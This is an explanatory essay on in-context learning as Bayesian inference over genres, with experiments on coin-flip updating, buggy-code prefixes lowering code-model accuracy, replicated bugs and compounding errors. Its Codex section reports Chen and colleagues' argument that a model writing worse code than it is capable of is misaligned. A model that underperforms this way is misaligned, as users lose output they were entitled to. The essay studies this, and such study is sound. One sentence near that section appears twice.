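Without a label, the only evidence of a document's genre is its text. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proved that under certain conditions this evidence is enough for the genre weights to settle on the correct genre. They then built a small artificial corpus to test whether trained networks behave the same way.

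Xie and colleagues study in-context learning, in which a model gives better answers when the prefix contains solved examples. When the prefix is the three lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish", although nobody trained it on this exercise and its parameters stay fixed. A prefix like this, with a few solved examples before an unsolved one, is called a few-shot prompt. In Xie and colleagues' account, the examples raise the weight of a genre in which a nationality tends to follow a name, such as short biographies, without teaching the model anything about nationalities.

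Each genre in their theory is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each, with the probability of the next state depending only on the current one. In a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", usually in that order. Another genre has the same states but different probabilities of moving between them. Each document comes from drawing a genre from the prior and running its hidden Markov model, so the mixture formula describes the corpus exactly and the list of genres is known.

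Few-shot prompts rarely occur in such a corpus. A biography continues from the nationality to the occupation, but the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every transition between examples is improbable. It isn't obvious that such an unnatural prefix should give sensible genre weights.

### Why the wrong genres drop out

Write S for the n solved examples, x for the test input, y for a possible answer and g* for the genre that generated the examples. The mixture formula gives

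p(y | S, x) = Σ_g p(y | S, x, g) · p(g | S, x)

Now expand the genre weight by Bayes' rule and divide every term by p(S, x | g*). That number is the same for all the terms, so dividing by it doesn't change which answer is likeliest:

p(y | S, x) ∝ Σ_g p(y | S, x, g) · p(g) · exp(n · rₙ(g))

where rₙ(g) = (1/n) · log [ p(S, x | g) / p(S, x | g*) ]

rₙ(g) is the log likelihood ratio between g and g*, averaged over the examples. It is zero for g*, so the exponential is 1 however many examples there are. If rₙ(g) converges to a negative number for every other genre, the exponentials for those genres shrink towards zero as the number of examples grows, and only the g* term remains. The model then answers as it would if given the genre.

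Inside an example, the tokens come from g*, so g* predicts them better on average than any other genre does. The expected advantage is a sum of KL divergences, one for each of the k tokens in the example. The joins are different, because no genre generated them. A join that is equally improbable in every genre cancels out of the ratio, however improbable it is. It does harm only if a wrong genre gives it a higher probability than g* does. Xie and colleagues bound that harm with two error terms and require, for every wrong genre g,

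Σⱼ KLⱼ(g* ‖ g) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here ε_delim reflects how much the probability of the separator between examples, such as a line break, can vary between genres. The other term, ε_start, is the negative logarithm of the smallest probability that g* gives to any opening state.

Suppose there are five genres with equal priors, each example gives 2 nats of evidence against each wrong genre, and each join between examples gives 1.5 nats in favour of each wrong genre. The net evidence for the correct genre is then 0.5 nats per example, so its weight is about 0.40 after two examples, 0.93 after eight and almost 1 after 64. If each join gave 2.5 nats instead, every further example would shift weight towards the wrong genres.

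The condition is hard to meet. Xie and colleagues' corpus has 100 hidden states, so the smallest opening probability is at most 1/100 and ε_start is at least 4.6 nats. A ten-token example would have to provide more than 0.46 nats per token, and a three-token example more than 1.5. But both error terms are worst-case bounds, so in-context learning may work even when the condition fails. Xie and colleagues also prove that if some genres are too similar to meet the condition, the extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k as the example length k grows. Genres that are hard to tell apart also tend to give the same answers, so confusing them adds little error.

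The theorem guarantees only that the most likely answer will be the same as under the correct genre, not that the probabilities will be right. It also assumes that the corpus contains the correct genre and that the model has learned the corpus distribution perfectly. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, relax some of these conditions with a proof that covers many other kinds of mixture, needs only a finite number of examples and allows for imperfect pre-training. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

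### The experiment

Xie and colleagues' corpus, GINC, contains 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens each, or about 10 million tokens in total. Each document belongs to one of five equally likely genres. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, as a biography might pair Einstein with nationality, and a fixed table gives the token for every pair. The tokens are meaningless strings of letters. The genres differ only in the order in which properties tend to appear. In every genre, the entity stays the same from one token to the next at least 90% of the time.

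The researchers trained transformers of three sizes on these documents, along with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text through a running memory. They tested the networks on prompts with 0 to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. An answer counted as correct if the network's most likely token was also the most likely under the true genre. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. The results for 64 examples of ten tokens are below, with 95% intervals.

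| Network | Parameters | Validation loss, vocabulary 50 | Accuracy (%), vocabulary 50 | Vocabulary 100 | Vocabulary 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29M | 1.50 | 60.2 ± 5.7 | 67.4 ± 4.7 | 92.8 ± 1.9 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85M | 1.33 | 81.2 ± 7.1 | 84.6 ± 3.0 | 98.4 ± 0.4 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115M | 1.33 | 84.7 ± 3.4 | 88.7 ± 1.6 | 98.1 ± 0.5 |
| LSTM | 28M | 1.35 | 95.8 ± 1.1 | 95.8 ± 1.5 | 99.2 ± 1.1 |

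With a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers have the same validation loss but accuracies of 81.2% and 84.7%. Xie and colleagues suggest that size may improve in-context learning without lowering the loss. These two networks are weak evidence for that, because their accuracy intervals overlap and the 12-layer network is the more accurate one with a vocabulary of 150. The LSTM is a better example of a model with higher loss but better accuracy. Its loss is slightly higher than that of the 16-layer transformer, but it is 11 points more accurate with a quarter of the parameters.

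One likely reason is that identifying the genre quickly hardly affects the average loss. By the bound on the value of source labels, knowing which of five equally common genres a text belongs to saves an ideal predictor at most log 5, or 1.6 nats, over the whole text. The transformers process up to 1,024 tokens at a time, so the saving is under 0.002 nats per token, too small to show in a loss rounded to two decimals. But a few-shot prompt may be only a few dozen tokens long, and the answer can depend entirely on the genre.

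To predict accurately on GINC, a network has to infer the genre and also work out which hidden state the test input has reached. The second task is harder with a vocabulary of only 50, because many states share a token. Xie and colleagues say this is why larger vocabularies are easier. So the 4-layer transformer's rise from 60.2% to 92.8% doesn't mean it got that much better at recognising genres.

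Three changes to the set-up stopped in-context learning in the 4-layer transformer. When the training corpus had only one genre, extra examples in the prompt didn't help, as one would expect if examples work by identifying the genre. In-context learning also failed when the network was trained on random transitions, although this training included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. It failed again when the network was trained on the original five genres but prompted with others. Examples could help this network use what it had learned in training, but not learn a new genre.

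That last failure may not occur with richer corpora. In *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) distinguish recognising a skill from learning a new one, and describe an experiment in which Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions. Networks trained on few functions behaved like an ideal Bayesian choosing among those functions. Networks trained on many behaved like least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data, which also works on functions outside the training set. GINC has only five genres, so it can't rule out the second behaviour in a large language model.

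Accuracy also depended heavily on the order of the examples. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of ten sets of four examples, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. An exact mixture could also be sensitive to order on this corpus, because the entity usually persists from one token to the next, even across a separator. The last example before the test input is therefore misleading evidence about which entity the test input concerns. It is unclear whether this explains differences as large as 40%.

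In a variant of GINC with 12 genres and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unnatural layout is distracting at first. In terms of the theory, this would mean that the joins between examples initially outweigh the evidence the examples provide.

They also tested a prediction of the theory on GPT-3 using LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 69.8% right with five short passages as examples and 70.7% with five longer ones, even though the test passages were short. Repeating the five short examples to make ten gave 69.6%, while ten different short examples gave 71.4%. Genre inference predicts this order, since a longer passage carries more evidence of genre and a repeated one adds almost none. However, the differences are under two points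 and could easily have other causes.

### A low loss does not guarantee in-context learning

The proof assumes that the model has learned the corpus distribution exactly. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used the same mixture of hidden Markov models to prove that a close approximation does not guarantee the right answer. For any KL divergence above zero, however small, and any sufficiently long few-shot prompt, some distribution within that divergence of the corpus distribution gives the wrong answer.

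The reason is that few-shot prompts are so rare in the corpus. Suppose that one document in a billion begins with a certain prompt, and that a model gives the correct answer after that prompt a thousandth of the probability it should have. This adds at most about 7 billionths of a nat to the average loss per document. The error would have almost no effect on training, but someone who used that prompt would conclude that the model can't do the task.

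Reizinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with a transformer trained on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. No such string can begin "abaa", so the loss places no constraint on how a model continues it. When they gave the network impossible openings of eight symbols, its continuation still made the numbers of a's and b's equal in 43.7% of cases. Using an additional training signal, they produced two more networks with the same test loss, one that usually balanced the numbers after impossible openings and one that usually didn't, so loss alone didn't determine the behaviour. They attribute the first network's partial success to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

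Wies and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by assuming that the network's next-token probabilities are close to those of the corpus after every possible prefix, including prefixes that almost never occur. Pre-training does not guarantee this, because it minimises the average loss over text that does occur. Experiments on real language models give mixed evidence.

### Examples with the wrong answers

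If examples mainly identify a genre, their answers may not need to be correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using six models up to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They scored each model's possible answers in two ways. The usual method compares the probabilities of the answers given the question, while what they call the channel method compares the probabilities of the question given each answer. Prompts normally had 16 examples.

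Replacing the correct answers with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Other changes lowered it more. In three of the four set-ups that Min and colleagues examined closely, replacing the example questions with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as the answers lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method, but by at most 2 under the channel method. Using more than eight examples helped little.

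Genre inference explains much of this. Suppose the examples are film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative". The subject, the two labels and the layout all suggest a collection of labelled reviews. If no genre in the corpus labels its reviews at random, a wrong label is about equally improbable in all of them, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Once the weights favour labelled reviews, the model answers from what it learned about such collections in training, where the labels were mostly right.

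Examples whose labels are always wrong are harder to explain. When a task has two possible answers, such examples consistently demonstrate the reversed task. If only one labelled collection in a thousand reverses its labels, and each reversed label is nine times as likely there as elsewhere, ideal updating would favour the reversed task after four examples. Yet with 16 examples, three of the four set-ups in Min and colleagues' test kept at least 92% of the benefit of correct examples even when every answer was wrong. The exception was GPT-J on classification, whose score dropped by nearly 10%. Either reversed labels are much rarer in the training text than one in a thousand, or these models gave their examples far less weight than Bayes' rule requires. The second possibility would fit Bigelow and colleagues' finding that each further example counts for less than the one before.

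Some models do use the answers. Dalal and Misra, citing other researchers' experiments, note that language models can adapt quickly to flipped labels, depending on their size. A defender of genre inference can explain this by adding a genre for reversed tasks. But if defenders can add genres after seeing the results, the account will fit almost any result, so it predicts little unless they fix the list of genres in advance.

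### Coin flips and Bayes' rule

The list of genres is easy to specify for coin flips, because each possible bias of the coin is a genre. The flips so far are the prefix. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used coin flips to test whether models update their predictions by Bayes' rule.

Genre weights don't change on average when a model draws the next token from its own predictions. The predicted probability of heads in a series of coin flips also stays the same on average when the next flip is drawn from the prediction, provided the order of the flips carries no information. Suppose 35 of 50 flips were heads and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The probability of heads on the next flip is then 36/52, or 0.692. It rises to 0.698 if that flip is heads and falls to 0.679 if it is tails, and the average of these, weighted by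 their probabilities, is still 0.692. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If a model's predictions drift in one direction on average as its own samples are added to the data, the model is treating those samples as new information.

Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Over the next 25 flips, the predictions mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 flips, they fell outside that range more often. The models did worse on numbers drawn from a bell curve, where all but GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on made-up patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

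This is strong evidence against the claim that the models treat such data as independent draws and update exactly. It is weaker evidence against genre inference, because a perfect model of real text could fail the same test. People who make up "random" flips tend to alternate too much. A model that gives some weight to invented lists will expect tails right after heads, but less so two flips later, so its predictions for the next two flips will differ. Xie and colleagues make the related point that, in their own corpus, the examples in a prompt are not independent under the pre-training distribution.

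Long outputs also give a model more chances to leave the task. Falck and colleagues point out that even a small chance of this at each step adds up. With a 1% chance per flip, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. They therefore rely mainly on the shorter runs.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact Bayesian updating fails and measure the deviation as the KL divergence of the model's predictions from those of an ideal Bayesian. After 256 coin flips, the divergence was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. Before scoring, the researchers mixed 1% of a uniform guess into each prediction, which limits the penalty for overconfidence.

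The smaller model's predicted probability of heads was off by about four percentage points on average, a larger error than these losses suggest. A program that simply used the fraction of heads so far would have been within half a point of the ideal. Chlon and colleagues also compare the models with that simple rule, and find them closer to the Bayesian predictions, especially with few examples. This is a low bar, because after a single flip of heads the rule gives tails a probability of zero. Their results show that the models update roughly correctly on easy data, but the models could plausibly be using methods other than Bayesian inference.

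Most uses of language models look nothing like coin flipping. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous output. The average probabilities of the answers drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. When the prompt already contained five answers sampled separately from the same model, most of the drift disappeared. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove one. One possible explanation for the early drift, which their experiment doesn't test, is that the model is still inferring what sort of list it is continuing.

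More recent models can do much better if allowed to reason at length before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares models with an ideal Bayesian on tasks including twenty questions. Without reasoning, the models' beliefs were far from the ideal after only a few observations, but modern reasoning models came close to it at every stage when allowed to reason. This is good evidence that these models can do Bayesian calculations, but little evidence about whether next-token prediction is itself a Bayesian calculation, because a model that reasons first adds its working to the prefix and conditions its final answer on it.

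### One distribution, many possible genres

Even if a network passed every test of Bayesian updating, the genres in the formula might not correspond to anything in the network or in the world.

An old puzzle in probability shows why. Put one red and one black ball in an urn. Draw a ball at random, return it with another of the same colour, and repeat. The sequence of colours has exactly the same distribution as flips of a coin with a bias chosen uniformly at random beforehand. No amount of output can distinguish the coin, which has a hidden bias from the start, from the urn, which has only a growing record of past draws. A model that predicts the sequence perfectly might therefore correspond to either.

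The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that any sequence whose order carries no information can be described in terms of a hidden bias. If the sequence is infinite, that description is also unique, because the long-run share of red balls determines the bias. It is unique only if the draws must be independent once the bias is known. Words in a document are not independent even when the genre is known, and without some such requirement, one can merge or split genres freely and keep the formula exact.

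Researchers have chosen different hidden variables. Mao and colleagues list studies in which the variable is a set of transition probabilities, a topic or a representation of a task inside the network, and they accept any hidden information that helps in-context learning. The choice can determine whether a model counts as having learned something new. In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, the least-squares behaviour looks like learning if the genres are the functions in the training set, but it is the recognition of one more genre if the genres are all possible linear functions with a broad prior.

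The genres in GINC are more than a convenient way to sort text, in the sense that the experimenters used them to write the documents, and removing all but one stopped in-context learning. Ordinary documents also have different origins, since a court opinion and a forum post come from different people with different purposes. Source is therefore a better basis for genres than an arbitrary sorting, but this doesn't show that a trained network sorts text by source.

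Changing the corpus would be a sharper test. Suppose a developer doubles the amount of legal text relative to everything else and trains a new model. The mixture formula predicts that the odds of the legal genre will double after every prefix. After an ambiguous opening, its weight might rise from 0.2 to 0.33, which would visibly change the continuation. After a full page of a contract, its weight would rise from 0.999 to 0.9995, too small a change to notice. Sorting documents by whether their word count is even or odd predicts no visible change in either case. If the developer changed the mix of sources but kept the mix of topics constant, the test could also distinguish genres based on source from genres based on topic.

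Evidence from inside the network would help too. Higuchi and colleagues trained classifiers that could identify which grammar was in use from a network's activations, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information to make its predictions. To show that, a researcher would have to change the activations in a way that corresponds to a given change in genre weight, then check that the continuations change by the amount the formula predicts, across many unrelated prefixes. Work on the internal directions that correspond to personas is a step toward such a test.

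## Code completion after buggy code

A prefix can select the quality of a continuation as well as its genre. If some programmers are more careless than others, a mistake near the top of a file is evidence that more mistakes will follow, so a model that predicts files well should write worse code after a mistake. This is easy to test because anyone can run the code and check its output.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, ran such a test on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub. The further training was still next-token prediction, so it taught Codex to write likely code, whether or not that code was correct. Codex is obsolete, but the experiment is still the clearest of its kind.

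The test problems came from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises that the same researchers wrote by hand. Each exercise gives a function's name and description, the model writes the rest, and automatic tests check the result. For 30 of the exercises, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug. One of these functions should sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but a wrong variable name makes it sort the letters of the whole sentence, once for every word.

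Codex completed 158 test problems, each placed below three solved exercises, at a sampling temperature of 0.2. The three solutions were either all correct or all subtly wrong, and none of them solved the test problem. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding a comment with an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. With no solved exercises, Codex did significantly worse than after correct ones.

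### Why a better predictor writes worse code

Suppose that GitHub has two genres of code, careful and careless. Write a for the model's chance of solving the test problem when it continues careful code, b for its chance when it continues careless code, and w for the weight of the careless genre. The chance of a correct solution is then (1 − w)·a + w·b. Subtracting this chance after buggy examples from the chance after correct ones gives

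gap = (a − b) · (w after buggy examples − w after correct examples)

Suppose 20% of code is careless, and a solution contains a bug half the time in careless code and a tenth of the time in careful code. Each buggy example multiplies the odds that the code is careless by five, so three of them raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.97. Three correct examples lower it to 0.04. If the model solves the test problem 40% of the time in careful code (a) and 20% of the time in careless code (b), it solves the problem 39% of the time after three correct examples and 21% of the time after three buggy ones.

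A model that ignored the bugs in a prefix and continued with careful code would have a higher training loss, because it would give too little probability to the mistakes that usually follow. This assumes that bugs cluster in real code, and there is some evidence that they do. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which one-line bugs were more frequent where a single developer had written a large block of code.

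Both factors in the formula should grow with model size. A small model can't distinguish a subtly wrong solution from a right one, so its weights on the two genres barely change, and it solves few problems in either genre. But better problem-solving would widen the gap even if genre inference didn't improve. If buggy examples halved the success rate at every size, the gap would grow from 5 points to 20 as the success rate after correct examples rose from 10% to 40%. The growing gap therefore fits the mixture account but isn't strong evidence for it. The ratio of the two success rates would be more informative.

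The low temperature also makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. Suppose a solution depends on one choice between two tokens, and buggy examples lower the probability of the right one from 0.6 to 0.4. Sampling at a temperature of 0.2 turns this into a fall from 0.88 to 0.12, but it would almost erase a fall from 0.9 to 0.7. The experiment therefore establishes the direction of the change in the model's distribution better than its size.

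The instruction's failure is less surprising given that Codex had learned to continue files rather than follow requests. A comment asking for correct code is just another line of the file to continue. It might make careful code slightly more likely, but the three examples of buggy code have the opposite effect.

### A working definition of "capable"

The drop in quality is interesting only if Codex could have done better. Chen and colleagues call a model capable of a task if it has the capacity, even a latent one, to perform it. They give two sufficient conditions. The first is that someone can get the model to do the task by changing the prompt, fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, altering the network directly, or using another technique that draws out existing abilities instead of adding new ones. The second is that the model can do another task that requires this one.

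Their experiment needs only the first of those techniques. Codex writes better code after correct examples, so it is capable of writing better code. Here, "can do" means that a result is likely after at least one prefix. That sense is fair in this case because the examples don't contain the answer.

Fine-tuning is harder to judge. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample each, and a version fine-tuned on standalone, correctly implemented functions solved 37.7%. Presumably, fine-tuning produced some of that gain by drawing out what the model could already do and some by teaching it something new. The definition requires separating these two effects but gives no method for doing so.

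Chen and colleagues argue that Codex is misaligned. Their definition requires that the model give a worse output when it could give one the user would prefer, and that it be able to distinguish situations where the user wants good code from those where the user doesn't. For the second condition, they assume, without testing it, that fine-tuning could easily teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code. The assumption is plausible, but a reader who rejects it can accept all the measurements and still disagree that Codex is misaligned.

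### Confusion, copying or inference

The model may have written bad code after the buggy examples only because they were unfamiliar, just as it would after a page of random characters, in which case the result would have nothing to do with genre. Chen and colleagues raise this objection themselves but doubt that it explains much. GitHub contains plenty of poor code, and they designed the bugs to resemble common ones, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos in code that compiles and often runs.

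That is a good reply about each bug taken separately, but the whole prefix is more unusual. It has three neat descriptions in a row, several with sample outputs, each followed by a function that doesn't do what the description asks. Files like that may well be rare even on GitHub. A control with correct solutions written in an equally unusual way would help test whether the model is just confused. If those solutions lowered the success rate just as much, confusion would be enough to explain the drop.

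Codex might also have copied particular mistakes. An off-by-one error in an example could make another off-by-one error more likely without making other kinds of bugs more likely. One could test this by giving examples with only one type of bug and counting the other types in the output. The mixture formula could accommodate copying by adding a genre for programmers who make off-by-one errors, but the same freedom to add genres after seeing the results weakened the account of reversed labels.

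Chen and colleagues expected the mixture account to extend beyond bugs, so that insecure code would follow insecure code and biased code would follow biased code.

 Chen and colleagues expected insecure code to follow insecure code, and biased code to follow biased code, for the same reason.

### When the bug is inside the function

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), Dinh, Zhao and colleagues report a much larger drop. They took correct HumanEval solutions, replaced one operator with its opposite (a plus with a minus, for example), cut the function off at some later line and had models finish it. The table gives pass@1, the percentage chance that a single sample passes all the tests.

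| Model | Correct beginning | Buggy beginning | Beginning removed | Suspect line rewritten first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350M parameters | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 14.1 |
| CodeGen, 2B | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 24.9 |
| InCoder, 1B | 41.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 9.1 |
| InCoder, 6B | 50.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 16.4 |

The bug is part of the program under test and the model can't change it, so the fall from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1% doesn't necessarily show that careless code leads to more careless code. Even a flawless continuation of the original function fails, because the researchers kept only changes that broke the program. To pass, the model has to notice the bug and compensate for it in the code it adds, which is sometimes impossible.

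Dinh and colleagues inspected failures of the larger CodeGen model and found that in 90% of instances, its common completions were the same after the buggy beginning as after the correct one. Genre inference predicts that the bug will change the continuation, so most of these failures are evidence that the model failed to detect the bug rather than that it imitated a careless programmer.

The same figures show that the gap in points is a poor measure of how well a model handles buggy code. The gap is wider for the larger CodeGen model (51.8 points) than for the smaller one (42.3), but the larger model keeps more of its original success rate (5.6% compared with 1.6%).

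The last column shows the scores after repairing a suspect line. Dinh and colleagues found the line by looking for tokens much less probable than the most likely alternative at that position, then had a second model rewrite it. CodeGen 2B's score rose from 3.1% to 24.9%, well above the 9.3% it got without any starting code. Token probabilities can therefore often reveal a bug even when the continuation does not account for it. On real mistakes from programming contests, the method scored 7.2%, below the 8.6% from discarding the code.

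### Lines that programmers first got wrong

A language model can write a bug even when the prefix contains none. Jesse and colleagues took 16,899 one-line bugs and their fixes from ManySStuBs4J, a dataset of mistakes in Java projects, and gave models only the code before each buggy line. The larger of two Codex models wrote the original bug 4,452 times, the fix 2,267 times, and neither in the remaining cases.

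The collection includes only places where a programmer made such a bug, which happens about once in 1,600 lines, so the ratio doesn't mean that Codex generally writes two bugs for every correct line. Even a perfect predictor of what programmers write would score badly if it were tested only where they made mistakes. The ratio is better evidence that models reproduce typical human mistakes than of how often they make mistakes overall.

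Adding one automatically generated comment above the line changed the counts to 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes. The comment generator had been given the corrected line, and the comment could have contained part of the answer, so Jesse and colleagues also tried comments generated from the buggy line. With these, Codex wrote 6,072 bugs and 3,880 fixes. That is 1.56 bugs per fix, still fewer than the 1.96 without a comment.

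The paper suggests that comments steer Codex towards more reliable, well-commented code, which would be genre inference. But misleading comments worsened the ratio between bugs and fixes by 13 to 19% for all seven other models. With Codex, they increased the number of both bugs and fixes, so much of the effect must come from the comment indicating what the next line is about.

Memorization of training data explains only part of the models' tendency to write bugs. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, checked the same 16,899 pairs against a public collection of code on which several open models had trained. In 67% of pairs, neither version appeared there. Models wrote the bug more often when only the bug had appeared, but they wrote bugs more often than fixes in every group, including the pairs where only the fix had appeared. The three sizes of StarCoder2, from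 3 to 15 billion parameters, differed very little.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also scored each line by its least probable token. The fix scored higher in 68 to 79% of pairs, and they conclude that a model can give the fix a higher probability and still produce the bug when sampled. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the chance of writing a line is the product of all its token probabilities. A line of ten tokens with probability 0.7 each has a probability of 0.028. A line with one token at 0.4 and nine at 0.95 has a lower minimum but a probability of 0.25, so the model would write it about nine times as often.

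*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) added a comparison with ordinary lines from the same projects. The researchers again ended the prompt just before the line that had once contained a bug. They scored the line each model wrote next by its similarity to the buggy and corrected versions, without running it.

| Model | Exact match with correct line, ordinary code | Exact match with fix, bug-prone code | Exact match with old bug |
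|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29.85% | 12.27% | 10.81% |
| GPT-4o | 33.52% | 27.66% | 27.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.85% | 13.92% | 11.90% |

All three had gone through post-training, and DeepSeek-R1 generates reasoning before its answer. Across the seven models in the main comparison, about 40% of the lines that Guo and colleagues classed as buggy were exact copies of the old bug (their abstract gives 44.44%, which doesn't match the published counts). GPT-4o's figures look like memorisation, because on a second collection, with bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, it copied the old bug only 6.16% of the time and the fix 11.16%. The two collections differ in more than age, so this comparison is only suggestive.

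### Newer coding models

Models with post-training still do worse when the prompt contains bugs. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tests how well models adapt existing code to a new setting. GPT-4o passed 53.20% of the tasks when the code contained bugs caused by the move and 68.67% when it didn't. For DeepSeek-V3 the figures were 53.24% and 71.06%. These drops are far smaller than those in Dinh and colleagues' study, perhaps partly because the models are much stronger and can edit the code they receive. The drops still combine the effect of failing to repair a bug with that of any tendency to imitate it.

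*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy et al., 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 538 buggy Python programs. Each program came with a correct diagnosis of the bug, a plausible but wrong diagnosis, or none. The models overwhelmingly rejected the wrong diagnoses when asked separately whether they were right. But when repairing the programs, they did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with a correct one, and the three open models did worse than with no diagnosis. GPT-5.3 Codex was the most resistant to wrong diagnoses.

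This test uses wrong instructions rather than buggy examples, and a model that follows a user's diagnosis is to some extent doing its job. The result still bears on the definition of capability, because the same model can identify an error after one prefix and act on it after another. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't recognise the mistake. An instruction hardly affected the original Codex in 2021, but instructions affect these models so strongly that a wrong one can do real damage.

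None of these later studies repeats the 2021 design, which placed complete but faulty solutions to other problems before a new problem. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that relevant, correct examples in a prompt can substantially reduce bugs, which is the beneficial side of the effect. We don't yet know how much three subtly wrong examples would harm a leading coding model of 2026, though this would be inexpensive to test.

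### Popular errors of fact

Models can make a similar mistake with facts, since a false belief that many people repeat is a likely continuation of a question about it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, for instance, scored 17 points below a version with 125 million parameters. The researchers had dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which biased the test against that model but not against GPT-J. Later base models reversed the trend. In Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 33% with 7 billion parameters to 50% with 70 billion, and post-training raised the larger model's score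 to 64%. A larger model learns popular errors better, but it also learns more about the truth and the kinds of text that state it, so the score can rise or fall with size.

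## Models that continue their own mistakes

In the experiments on buggy code, people put the bugs in the prefix, but a model can also add mistakes of its own. Each token it samples becomes part of the prefix and further evidence of what kind of text it is, so one mistake can make another more likely.

Suppose a corpus of worked calculations comes from careful writers, who make errors on 2% of steps, and careless writers, who make errors on 30%. Careful writers produced 90% of the documents, so the expected error rate on the first step is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 4.8%. A careless writer is 15 times as likely to make an error on a given step, so a single error raises the probability that the writer is careless from 0.1 to 0.625.

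| Steps so far | Weight of careless writer | Expected error rate on next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 4.8% |
| One error | 0.625 | 19.5% |
| Two errors | 0.96 | 28.9% |
| Ten correct steps | 0.004 | 2.1% |
| Ten correct steps, then one error | 0.05 | 3.5% |

An error does far less damage after ten correct steps, because those steps have nearly ruled out the careless writer.

The table describes single runs. Over many runs of an ideal model, the average error rate stays at 4.8% at every step, because the genre weights don't change on average when a model draws from its own predictions. About nine runs in ten settle into careful work and one in ten into careless work. The feedback makes the runs differ, but it can't by itself lower average accuracy.

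Real networks also make mistakes that don't come from imitating a writer, for example because they are bad at arithmetic. In the prefix, these mistakes look just like a careless writer's. Each error adds 2.7 nats to the log odds of the careless writer and each correct step subtracts 0.34, so the weights drift towards the careless writer whenever more than about 11% of steps are wrong. A network that begins by continuing careful work but gets 15% of its sums wrong will therefore end up imitating a careless writer and adding imitated mistakes to its own.

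### A running total over 100 turns

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this feedback with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words and gives each one a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn supplies one word, and the model must add that word's number to a running total and reply with only the new total. The researchers ran 100 versions of the task on Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion.

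All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would take 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

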